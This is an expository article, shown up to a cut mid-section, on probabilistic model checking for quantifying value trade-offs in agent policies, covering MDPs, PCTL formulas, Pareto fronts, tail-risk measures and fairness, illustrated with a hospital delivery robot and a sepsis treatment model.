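# Probabilistic model checking as a way to show the value trade-offs in an agent's policy

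## Policies, Markov models and Pareto fronts

Probabilistic model checking is a family of automatic methods for working out how a system that involves chance will behave. The user writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise question about it, such as how likely a robot is to reach its destination within ten minutes. A program called a model checker computes the answer. Computer scientists first developed these methods to check randomised programs. They now also apply them to agents, meaning robots and software that choose their own actions. An agent's choices often serve one value but harm another, and model checking can quantify both sides of this trade-off. Whether the people affected can understand the trade-off from these numbers is a further question, partly mathematical and partly psychological.

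### States, actions and policies

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicine to a nurses' station at night. People on the ward want the medicine to arrive on time and the robot to wake nobody. The robot can drive straight through the ward, go around by the service corridor, or wait at the door until the ward is clear and then cross.

At any moment the robot is in some *state*, a description of everything that affects what happens next: where it stands, how late it is, whether a nurse is walking the ward. Each state allows certain actions. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. Researchers also call it a strategy, scheduler or adversary. A deterministic policy never chooses at random.

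The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the model checker Storm, define it as a tuple:

M = (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L)

Here S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and Act is a finite set of actions. P gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and each action available in it. AP is a set of labels, such as "delivered" or "patient awake", and L records which labels hold in each state. Modellers often add rewards, which are quantities that accumulate as the agent acts. Despite the name, a reward can also measure something undesirable, such as minutes of travel.

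In a Markov model, the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For example, if a patient wakes more easily the second time the robot passes, the state has to include the number of passes so far.

An MDP combines an agent's choices with chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the robot can choose to head east or southeast. If it heads east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4. A policy settles every choice of this kind in advance, leaving an *induced Markov chain* with the same states and fixed probabilities of moving between them.

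### What a model checker computes

A *property* is a precise statement about the model's behaviour whose probability can be computed, such as "the robot delivers within ten minutes", or a precisely defined quantity whose expected value can be computed, such as "the number of patients woken before the robot is back at its dock".

A property has one definite value on a Markov chain, and a model checker finds it by solving equations. *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape* (Katoen, 2016) uses the example of an old algorithm that imitates a six-sided die with a fair coin. The first flip selects one half of the faces, such as one to three. Two more flips have four equally likely results. Three of them name a face, and the fourth sends the procedure back to repeat those two flips. The procedure can loop any number of times, but one equation covers the infinitely many possible runs. Let x be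 the probability of ending on face one after the first flip has selected the lower half. Then x = 1/4 + x/4, because a quarter of the time the face comes up at once and a quarter of the time the two flips start over. So x = 1/3, and with the first flip included the probability is 1/6, as on a fair die.

When the agent's choices are still open, the analysis has to consider its possible policies. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses. Verification checks whether a claim holds under every policy, for instance that the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. Synthesis searches for a policy that makes a claim true, or for the best one available, such as the policy most likely to reach the goal without entering a hazardous square.

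The model in these computations includes every state that the system can reach. Volk and colleagues' tutorial shows this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The software starts from the opening position and generates every position that can follow until it finds no new ones. A cut-down version of the game has 90 states and the full one about 22,500. With the best possible play, the players win with probability 0.63. The tutorial then holds that winning policy fixed and computes the probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives. This is 0.77, compared with 0.91 under a policy that aims only at cherries. This second step matters most for an agent's values, because a policy also has consequences for things it was not asked to pursue, and a model checker can compute those too if the model has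 labels for them.

Testing, by contrast, involves running the robot for many nights, real or simulated, and counting what happens. A mishap that occurs on one night in a thousand has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a thousand nights of testing. Model checking does not miss events because they are rare, so *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) credits it with guarantees "for all possible events in the system", where "the system" has to mean the model. If the modeller forgot that visitors sometimes sleep in chairs beside the beds, no state contains a sleeping visitor and the guarantee does not cover one. A week of trials on the real ward might well have revealed the omission.

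### From randomised algorithms to robots

Model checking dates from 1981, and the first papers on probabilistic programs followed soon after, according to Katoen. Random choices could make an algorithm faster, or solve problems in distributed computing that no deterministic algorithm could, but their effects were hard to reason about. Early work checked only whether a program met its specification with probability one. When several processes ran concurrently, their steps could interleave in different orders, and the program had to be correct even under the worst one. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) established how hard that check is and, for programs without concurrency, also showed how to compute the exact probability of meeting the specification. New formal languages then made it possible to ask about time limits, costs and rewards. *Multi-Objective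 Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to several properties at once. A survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describes a clear shift in recent years from checking finished systems to synthesising policies, especially for robots, some of which have worked in offices and care homes. Much of the mathematics carried over, but the open choices in an MDP now represent the agent's own decisions instead of those of a hostile scheduler.

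### Several values at once

Suppose that a model checker has computed two probabilities for each of the hospital robot's three deterministic policies.

| Policy | Medicine on time | Nobody woken |
|---|---|---|
| Ward route | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Service corridor | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Waiting for a clear ward | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An *objective* is a property together with the direction in which people want to improve it. This example has two objectives, and both probabilities should be high. Each row of the table is an *achievable point*, a list of values, one for each objective, that a single policy attains. The robot can be on time with probability 0.95 or leave everyone asleep with probability 0.95, but none of these three policies does both.

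*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) gives the usual definition of domination, under which one point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. No row in the table dominates another. The ward route is 0.25 better than the corridor on punctuality and 0.35 worse on quiet. Compared with waiting, it is 0.15 better on punctuality and 0.20 worse on quiet. The corridor is 0.10 worse than waiting on punctuality and 0.15 better on quiet. Waiting would dominate a fourth policy at (0.75, 0.75), so nobody who cares only about punctuality and quiet would have a reason to choose that policy. Lists of values therefore give only a partial order over policies, as *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) notes. Some pairs have no ranking until somebody decides how much each value counts.

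The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable points that no other achievable point dominates. On the front, improving one objective always means worsening another. The comparison includes every policy the model allows, even those that choose at random, so it is stricter than a comparison among a few named policies. Etessami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one decision and three actions. The first action reaches target one with probability 0.6 and never reaches target two. The second reaches target two with probability 0.8 and never reaches target one. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between the first and third actions reaches the targets with probabilities 0.55 and 0.25, a point that no single action gives. Because all such mixtures count, the front is a continuous line with corners at the three actions. In the hospital table, none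 of the three policies dominates another, but whether all three lie on the front also depends on what random mixtures of them can achieve.

Most designers of learning agents combine the objectives into a single reward, usually through a weighted sum, and train the agent to maximize its average, rather than working with fronts. With equal weights the three policies score 0.775, 0.825 and 0.80. The corridor policy scores highest, but a nurse cannot tell from the figure 0.825 that three deliveries in ten will be late. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with a household robot that has smashed a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, an agent with a single score can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451 units. An agent with separate objectives can report that swerving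 would have reduced the risk to the vase to almost nothing and raised the risk of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percent. The owner can dispute that answer, because the estimate for the dog may be wrong or a small bump to a dog may matter less than the designer assumed.

Hayes and colleagues also object to leaving the weighing to an engineer, who has to guess at other people's preferences and at how the numbers in the reward will change the behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports that even where one reward could express the behaviour people want, writing it down may require knowing the right trade-offs beforehand. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for keeping the trade-offs explicit, particularly in ethical matters.

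These are good arguments against hiding the weights, but they don't remove the need to weigh the values against each other. The robot has to take one route tonight, and the Pareto front doesn't determine which, as a weighted sum would. The disagreement is over whether people set the weights before or after they see the consequences.

Separate numbers can also leave out relevant information. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a recommender system has to work for every user, not just on average. The 0.60 in the first row of the table doesn't show whether the robot disturbs a different patient each time or always the one in the bed by the door. To find out, someone has to think of the question and add it as another property.

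### Two questions about making trade-offs clear

Whether a model checker can compute a policy's consequences faithfully is a separate question from whether people judge the policy better once they have seen those consequences. A night nurse may not understand a Pareto front even if it is correct, while a display that everyone understands may be based on a poor model.

The ward example shows why a faithful model is hard to achieve. A realistic model may have far more states than a board game. The robot's policy may be a trained neural network, which has no table of choices to read off. The probability that a passing robot wakes a sleeper is an estimate, possibly based on only a handful of nights.

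An experiment in a setting close to the hospital example provides evidence on the second question. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, studied an indoor delivery robot that trades travel time against collisions and against intruding on people in private areas. They gave each of 99 participants a set of preferences and asked whether the robot's proposed route was the best available for those preferences. Every participant saw the route on a map with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half of them also saw one to three alternative routes, with the gains and losses of each. The odds of a correct answer were about 3.8 times as high in that half (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Both groups had the figures for the robot's own route, so the improvement came from the comparison with the alternatives.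 This supports computing at least part of the front rather than reporting on one policy alone. However, the participants had an advantage over patients and nurses, because their preferences were given in dollars per second of travel and per collision, and they could use a calculator.

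## Turning values into quantities that can be computed

The hospital robot's punctuality and quiet could be expressed as numbers because someone had already decided which events count as a late delivery and which as waking a patient. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour, and treats turning a concept into a measure as a separate problem. For a model checker, that step means labelling states and then writing a formula about the labels.

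### Reaching, avoiding, deadlines and costs

Such formulas are usually written in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). A PCTL formula puts a bound on the probability of some course of events. F means "at some point from now on", U means "until" and ¬ means "not". The original logic could not express costs, so model checkers such as PRISM and Storm add an operator R, which puts a bound on an expected total.

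| Kind of property | Formula | Reading for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a state | P≥0.99 [ F delivered ] | With probability at least 0.99, the robot delivers the medicine sooner or later. |
| Avoiding one state until another | P≥0.8 [ ¬woken U docked ] | With probability at least 0.8, the robot gets back to its dock and wakes nobody before then. |
| Meeting a deadline | P≥0.9 [ F≤10 delivered ] | With probability at least 0.9, the robot delivers within ten minutes. |
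| Accumulating a cost | R(minutes)≤12 [ F docked ] | The robot's expected travel time until it is back at its dock is at most twelve minutes. |

Small differences in wording change what is computed. The label "woken" should hold only where the robot has woken somebody, or a patient who lies awake in pain would count against the robot. The second formula requires the robot to return, so a robot that breaks down silently in the corridor fails it. The probability that the robot wakes nobody, whether or not it returns, is one minus the probability of F woken. The ten in the third formula counts steps of the model, which are minutes only if every step lasts a minute. The expected total in the last row is finite only if the robot is certain to get back eventually, because otherwise the minutes keep adding up forever. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) therefore assumes that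 at least one policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state.

If the user replaces the bound with a question mark, as in P=? [ F≤10 delivered ], the model checker returns the probability, which is 0.95 for the ward route. Trade-offs need this form because users can't work out from a yes or no how much of one value was given up for another.

One value can also correspond to several formulas that rank policies differently. Suppose one policy wakes a single patient on 40 percent of nights, while another wakes five patients on 10 percent of nights. The second policy has a lower probability of waking anyone (0.1 against 0.4) but a higher expected number of patients woken per night (0.5 against 0.4). A model checker can compute both figures, but the people on the ward have to decide which one they mean by "quiet".

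### Constraint or objective

Each of these quantities can serve as a hard constraint or as an objective. A hard constraint rules out any policy that misses the bound, whatever its other merits, and gives no credit for exceeding it. If the quantity is an objective, every improvement counts and can make up for a loss in another objective.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer to express ethical requirements as constraints rather than penalties. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise sends the drone in a different direction. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else, so the best policy takes the shortest route, which passes over a children's playground. A designer could add a penalty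 for entering the playground, but its size would be a guess, and such guesses would become harder to defend as the number of dilemmas grew. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead require P≥0.75 [ ¬F playground ], which means that the probability of the drone never entering the playground must be at least 0.75.

Their results show that setting the threshold is itself a trade-off between reward and safety. The policy with the highest reward earned 142 points and almost never avoided the playground. A policy that just met the 0.75 threshold earned nearly 120, and policies that avoided the playground almost always earned about 110. Raising the probability of avoidance from 0.75 to near certainty therefore lowered the reward by roughly ten points, and whoever picked 0.75 decided that the children's additional safety was not worth those points. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend a risk analysis and a threshold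 that reflects the risk stakeholders will accept. The threshold cannot be set at complete certainty, because no policy in this model avoids the playground with a probability above 0.998.

The same thing happens on the ward. If the probability of waking nobody must be at least 0.80, the three policies in the hospital table still include one that meets the limit by waiting for a clear ward, and it delivers on time with probability 0.80. Raising the minimum to 0.81 leaves only the service corridor, which lowers the probability of delivering on time to 0.70. A nurse who agreed to either limit in advance would not know how much depended on a single percentage point. This is a good reason to compute the trade-off before setting the limits, even for people who think a patient's sleep should not be traded for punctuality.

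### Counts, measurements and improvised scales

Some quantities have no clear meaning when a model checker adds them up. Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three types of quantity in their delivery robot's trade-offs. Collisions are counts of events, and most people can follow a statement such as "the expected number of collisions is 0.8". Travel time is a standard measurement with a shared unit. Intrusiveness has no unit, so a modeller has to improvise a scale by assigning penalties to public, semi-private and private areas.

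Sukkerd and colleagues point out that an expected sum over such a scale has no well-defined meaning. Suppose the penalties are 0 for a public area, 1 for a semi-private one and 3 for a private one. A route through four semi-private areas scores 4 and a route through one private area scores 3, so the private route looks less intrusive. If the modeller had set the penalty for private areas at 5, the private route would look more intrusive. Both scales rank the areas in the same order, and nothing about the building gives the modeller a reason to choose one over the other.

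They address this by reporting how often each level of severity occurs, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. The user can then judge whether one private room is worse than four semi-private ones. However, this fixes only the explanation, because their planner still chooses its route by minimising a weighted sum that includes the improvised penalties. The arbitrary 3 or 5 therefore still influences where the robot goes. A modeller who wants to avoid that can treat each level of severity as a separate objective, although this increases the number of objectives.

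### Norms written as rules

Many of the things people expect from a robot, such as asking before calling for help, are closer to rules than to quantities. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe SLEEC, a language for such rules. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users start from a principle, such as autonomy, and agree on an observable proxy for it, such as the user's assent. They then tie the proxy to something the robot can detect and write a rule with a trigger, a response and, if needed, a time limit and exceptions.

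One example is a care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the robot detects someone lying on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must hold off for a while. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. An automatic check found that these rules conflict, although each looks reasonable alone. A person may fall and refuse help shortly before the smoke alarm goes off. Shortening the ban on calling to one minute resolved this. A second check, of all the rules together, found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to detect responsiveness.

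Other software checks a model of the robot against the rules. In one design, the robot was slow to stop fetching ingredients when its user fell, and the software returned a sequence of events in which the robot called for help after the four-minute limit.

All of these checks give yes-or-no answers about rules and timing, not probabilities. SLEEC rules also govern the response to particular conditions and do not set the system's overall objectives, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes representing the rules in fuzzy logic to resolve ethical dilemmas. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be true to a degree, but a degree of truth is not a probability. To bring a SLEEC rule into a trade-off, a modeller can add to the state a clock that starts when somebody falls, and label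 states "overdue" if the time limit has passed without a call. The formula P=? [ F overdue ] then gives the probability that the robot ever breaks the rule, which can be weighed against punctuality and quiet.

### Obligations derived from a reward

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead use deontic logic, the logic of what ought to be the case. To PCTL, which describes how an agent behaves, they add an operator for what the agent ought to bring about. A designer can then write that the drone ought to ensure P≥0.75 [ ¬F playground ] and compare this with what the drone does.

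Under their definition, an agent ought to ensure something exactly when every policy that maximises its expected reward guarantees it. To check this, the program computes a policy with the highest reward, deletes every action that this policy does not use, and passes the remaining model to Storm, which checks the PCTL formula. If several policies tie, the program picks one of them. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, the reported checks took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor.

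The logic can also express what an agent should do after it fails at something else. In one version of the drone example, the drone ought to reach a checkpoint where people inspect its cargo. If the wind pushes it north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to the start, with probability at least 0.6, and try again. To test this, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone north and ran the check from there.

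"Ought" here depends on the expected reward of each choice and does not have its everyday moral sense. In a small example from the paper, one choice is worth 7.5 on average and always brings about a result B, while the best alternative is worth 7 and brings about a result A. The agent therefore ought to ensure B. If the alternative were worth 10, the agent ought to ensure A, because a designer entered a different number and not because any moral fact changed. The check is best understood as comparing a reward with a norm that people have written down separately. If the result is negative, an agent trained on this reward, however well, will not reliably respect the norm, so it is useful to run the check before training.

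### What an average hides

Most of the quantities so far are probabilities or expected totals, and an expected total can hide who bears the harm. Suppose the robot works on a ward with ten patients and wakes patients four times a month on average. The expected total is four whether each patient can expect 0.4 wakings or the patient by the door can expect four and the others none. An average can also hide bad nights. A policy that wakes one patient every night has the same nightly average as one that wakes ten patients on only one night in ten.

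*Percentile queries* deal with the bad nights. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, define such a query as a list of conditions of the form

P[ fᵢ ≥ vᵢ ] ≥ αᵢ

where fᵢ is one of the quantities that the model tracks, vᵢ is the level it should reach and αᵢ is how often it should do so. For costs, the inner inequality points the other way. One of their examples asks for a policy that arrives within a set time in 95 percent of cases and keeps fuel consumption below a limit in half of them. Each condition applies separately. If a ward asks for punctuality on 90 percent of nights and quiet on 90 percent, the failures may fall on different nights, and it can count on getting both on only 80 percent.

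Percentile queries are harder to compute than averages because the model checker has to track how much of a quantity has accumulated so far, which multiplies the number of states. When the accumulated amounts are never negative, the algorithm that Randour and colleagues give takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the query. That may be tolerable, because models are usually large and queries short. Even a query with a single condition is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the amounts can also be negative, no algorithm can answer every query about several quantities. Some queries also require a policy that chooses at random. If one action serves only the first value and another only the second, an agent can satisfy each with probability one half only by choosing between the actions with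 equal probability.

A percentile is silent about how bad things get beyond it. If the robot wakes nobody on 95 percent of nights, the other 5 percent could involve one patient or the whole ward. *Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst cases. For a cost X and a fraction t, such as the worst tenth of nights, let v be the smallest value that X exceeds with probability at most t. This v is the *value at risk*. Meggendorfer defines

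CVaRₜ(X) = (1/t) · ( Pr[X > v] · E[X | X > v] + (t − Pr[X > v]) · v )

The second term is needed because the worst fraction t may include only part of the probability of a particular cost. In Meggendorfer's example, the cost is 2, 5, 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.20, 0.35, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15. The worst 40 percent consists of all the 9s and 8s, which make up 20 percent, and 20 of the 25 percentage points of 7s. The value at risk is 7 and the conditional value at risk is (0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.20 × 7) / 0.4 = 7.875, compared with an average of 5.65. When t is 1, the conditional value at risk equals the average, and as t shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case.

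Optimising the value at risk alone can do harm. Meggendorfer gives a model in which the policy with the best value at risk can have an arbitrarily long tail of bad outcomes, because the worst fraction t of runs does not affect the score. Conditional value at risk avoids this, but for accumulated costs the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The best policy may also need an enormous memory, since the right choice in a state can depend on the cost accumulated so far. In practice the computation is often feasible. In one test model, a robot must reach its charging station and freezes whenever a wandering janitor comes near. On the smallest grid, the lowest achievable average was 6.7 steps over all runs and 11.0 over the worst tenth. The faster of the two algorithms needed 221 seconds for a larger grid with 12,796 states, but only 3 seconds for a model of a communication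 protocol with 138,130 states.

Other kinds of payoff need less computation. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a payoff that depends only on which target the agent reaches first, and a payoff averaged over the long run. With one such quantity, they can optimise conditional value at risk in polynomial time. With several, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also found that tossing a coin to choose between two policies generally doesn't give the midpoint of their conditional values at risk, which makes trade-offs in tail risk more awkward to compute than trade-offs in expected values.

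If the policy is fixed, random simulation can estimate all of these measures at once. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical inequality to bound how far the observed distribution of outcomes can lie from the true one. With a thousand runs and 95 percent confidence, their cumulative probabilities differ by at most about 0.043 at any value. This bound does not depend on the number of states. In an example with 17 billion states, a thousand runs placed the 30th percentile between 10 and 11. The same runs gave a lower bound of 11.8 on the average but no upper bound, because a finite sample can't rule out rare and enormous values.

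### Comparing people and groups

None of these measures helps the patient by the door, because they depend only on the total. If the four wakings fall on the same nights under both policies, the total has the same distribution, and therefore the same percentiles and tail averages. To distinguish the policies, the model has to record who was woken.

The obvious step is to have one objective per patient, or per group of patients. With one per patient, the first policy has a value of 0.4 for each of the ten patients, and the second has a value of 4 for one patient and 0 for the other nine. Evaluating a fixed policy then takes ten computations instead of one. The computation needed for a whole Pareto front grows much faster with the number of objectives.

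Separate expected values still don't reveal one kind of unfairness. A policy could draw one bed at random at the start of the month and then always drive past that bed. Each patient's expected number of wakings would be 0.4, the same as if the robot had spread them evenly, but one patient would be woken about four times by the end of the month. To detect this, the modeller needs to check a property such as the probability that any one patient is woken three times or more, and the state has to contain a count for each patient.

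On a ward, the differences between patients' burdens may matter more than the level of each. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) studies properties that compare probabilities directly, such as one probability being at least twice another, or two being equal up to a tolerance ε. On the ward, such a property could require that patients by the door and patients by the window have the same chance of being woken, to within 0.05. The paper's algorithm gives the agent a reward of +1 when the first event happens and −1 when the second does, so the expected reward is the difference between the two probabilities. If its minimum and maximum over all policies both lie between −ε and ε, the two groups' chances of being woken differ by at most ε whatever the agent does.

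Comparing two probabilities in this way takes polynomial time. The running time grows exponentially only with the number of different events, because the model has to track which of them have already happened. With ten patients, it can need 1,024 copies of every state. Finding a policy that makes the probabilities equal is NP-complete, even for two events, if the policy cannot make random choices and must base each action only on the present state. When one robot serves two beds, choosing at random may be the only way to treat both patients alike.

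*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many comparisons at once and gives an example of what a property without comparisons can miss. Several processes sit in a ring and pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge into one. The standard requirement is that exactly one token remains in the end. A faulty version, in which one process never passes its token on, still meets this requirement. It fails only when the property compares the processes and requires neighbours to be equally likely to hold the token again and again. But equality alone is a poor goal for a ward, since a robot that wakes everybody every night achieves it, so the comparison has to be checked together with the total number of wakings.

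### Missing values and values without a scale

A model checker computes only the quantities that someone specifies, so a value nobody specified does not appear in the results. A neat table of the other values may leave the impression that nothing is missing. Omitting a value can also hide a policy worth considering. Suppose that the dominated fourth policy in the hospital example, at (0.75, 0.75), is the only one that keeps the robot away from a patient with dementia who is terrified of it. This policy might well lie on the Pareto front if the analysis included the patient's fear, but the people choosing would never see it if fear were left out.

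The usual reply is to draw up the list of values with the people affected. Calinescu and colleagues involve users, lawyers and ethicists from the start, and their tools can test whether a set of rules is enough to prevent bad outcomes, but only for the concerns that someone has entered. Calinescu and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is complete, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also start from a list of values that people have already identified, although their method learns from behaviour what each value means in practice.

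A better reply is that an explicit list can be inspected. A reward function can also leave out a value, and fewer people will notice the omission there. If a nurse reads the list and asks about frightened patients, the modeller can add a label and compute the new property without changing the policy. This works only if the model contains the relevant facts, such as which bed the patient sleeps in. The objection therefore stands in part, and no computation can establish that the list is complete.

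Another objection, that some values do not belong on a scale at all, combines two claims that need different answers. The first is that values such as dignity and punctuality have no common unit, so no number of minutes saved is worth a given loss of dignity. This is a problem for weighted sums, including the one Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use to represent a person's values. It is much less of a problem for a Pareto front, which does not require converting one value into another. Someone still has to choose a point on the front, but people routinely make such choices without a common unit.

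The second claim is that dignity cannot be measured even on a scale of its own. Defenders of model checking must partly concede this, because the computation measures only how often certain events happen, such as the robot entering a bathroom while someone is inside. People have to agree that these events are a fair proxy for dignity, and proxies can fail badly. In the care robot's rules, assent stood for autonomy, which seemed sensible until a check showed that the rule would leave an unconscious person on the floor. The check could expose this failure because someone had written the proxy down precisely enough to test, and had also recorded the robot's purpose of getting help to people who fall. Where stakeholders cannot agree on a proxy, Calinescu and colleagues accept that the right outcome may be to cancel the agent.

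## Reading off the consequences of one policy

For the ward route in the hospital table, the probability of delivering on time was 0.95 and the probability of waking nobody was 0.60. Both figures come from a single induced Markov chain, which is small enough to build and solve by hand.

### The ward route by hand

Suppose the route through the ward is clear with probability 0.9. If something blocks it, the robot waits and still arrives on time with probability 0.5. A patient is asleep near the route with probability 0.5, in which case the robot wakes them with probability 0.8 as it passes.

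The program starts at the initial state, with the robot at the ward door. It looks up the policy's action there, which is to drive on, and adds the states that can follow: "on schedule" with probability 0.9 and "blocked" with probability 0.1. It then does the same for each new state. A blocked robot ends up on schedule or behind schedule with probability 0.5 each, but only "behind schedule" is new. In either case the robot may come across a sleeping patient and may wake them. Every run ends in one of four final states, in which the medicine is on time or late and the robot has woken somebody or nobody. The program finds no new states after the tenth. The service corridor isn't among the ten, because this policy never turns into it.

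The model checker now sets up one equation for each state. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching a state with a certain label, such as "delivered on time", starting from s. If s has the label, x(s) is 1. If no path from s leads to the label, x(s) is 0. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′)

where π(s) is the policy's action in s and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A robot that is on schedule will deliver on time, so its value is 1, and a robot behind schedule has the value 0. The value for "blocked" is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the value for the initial state is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

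For the label "woken", a state with a sleeper near the route has the value 0.8. One step earlier, the value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 whether or not the robot is on schedule, so the value at the start is also 0.40. The probability of waking nobody is therefore 0.60.

The rule about states that cannot reach the label is necessary for the computation. Without it, the equation for a final state, which leads only back to itself, would be x = x, which is true of any number. Model checkers avoid this by first searching the chain for states with no path to the label.

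Once the chain exists, answering further questions takes little extra work. The probability that the robot is on time and wakes nobody is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, because lateness and waking are independent in this model. On a real ward they might be dependent, since a blocked robot could run late and also wake patients by humming beside their beds. The joint probability would then be different.

Most chains contain loops, so we can't solve them by working backwards from the end as above. Storm usually solves the equations for these chains by repeated approximation, with a default precision of one in a million. When Volk and colleagues relaxed the precision to 0.1, the computed chance of winning their Orchard game dropped from 0.63 to 0.58. Papers in this field often call their results exact, meaning that they contain no sampling error, but a small numerical error can remain.

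### Policies without a table of choices

The ward policy is simple enough to write down. A policy produced by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, is usually a neural network. The construction above still works for a network, because it needs only the policy's action in one state at a time, which a network can give.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool built on this idea. The tool passes each newly found state to the trained network, receives an action, adds the states that can follow, and sends the finished chain to Storm. It uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and design don't matter. In one test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which had about 119 million transitions, but it could solve the chain for one trained policy, which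 had 29 million. Building the chain took 52 minutes and solving it took under four. On a twelve-by-twelve grid even the chain was too large, so policies of that kind need other methods.

The same procedure works when a language model makes the choices. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turned each state into a written prompt and translated the answer back into an action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer. They also gave the model no memory of earlier steps, so their method doesn't cover most language-model agents in practical use.

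One of the test worlds is a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with holes, where the agent should reach a frisbee but often slips sideways. Four small open models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, against 0.18 for a conventionally trained network. These models were weak even in 2025, so their scores are little evidence about current ones. The fifth, a version of Mistral, had a probability of exactly 0, but its chain had only four states and ten transitions. That is what results if the model always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge of the grid forever. Anyone who checked only safety would have picked this policy, even though it never reaches the frisbee, which is at least six moves away.

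### A treatment policy for sepsis

The fullest worked example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes.

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turns the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into an MDP for testing learning algorithms. It divides each stay into four-hour blocks, describes the patient in each block by 47 features such as age, vital signs and laboratory values, and groups similar descriptions into clusters. The resulting MDP has 716 states and 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The transition probabilities are frequencies from the records. For example, if doctors gave a treatment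 100 times in one state and 30 of those patients moved to a particular next state, the probability of that transition is 0.3. The agent earns 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of survival.

Doctors rarely or never gave some treatments in some states, which leaves too few cases to estimate the frequencies of their outcomes reliably. If an agent chooses one of these treatments, the model substitutes a random choice among the treatments that doctors gave more often. The model therefore contains almost no terrible treatments. An agent that picks doses at random achieves a survival probability of 0.78, the same as the doctors' policy estimated from the records.

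In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) added an initial state that distributes patients in the same proportions as in the records, and first analysed the full model. The best policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst gives 0.633. Within this model, then, the choice of treatment policy affects survival for at most about 24 in 100 patients.

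To check more than survival, Gross labelled states by their clinical features. A state counted as severe organ dysfunction if its SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, was in the top quarter. Under every policy, the probability of reaching such a state is at least 0.44, and the probability of reaching a state with low blood pressure is at least 0.53. The probability of surviving without entering severe organ dysfunction is between 0.30 and 0.47.

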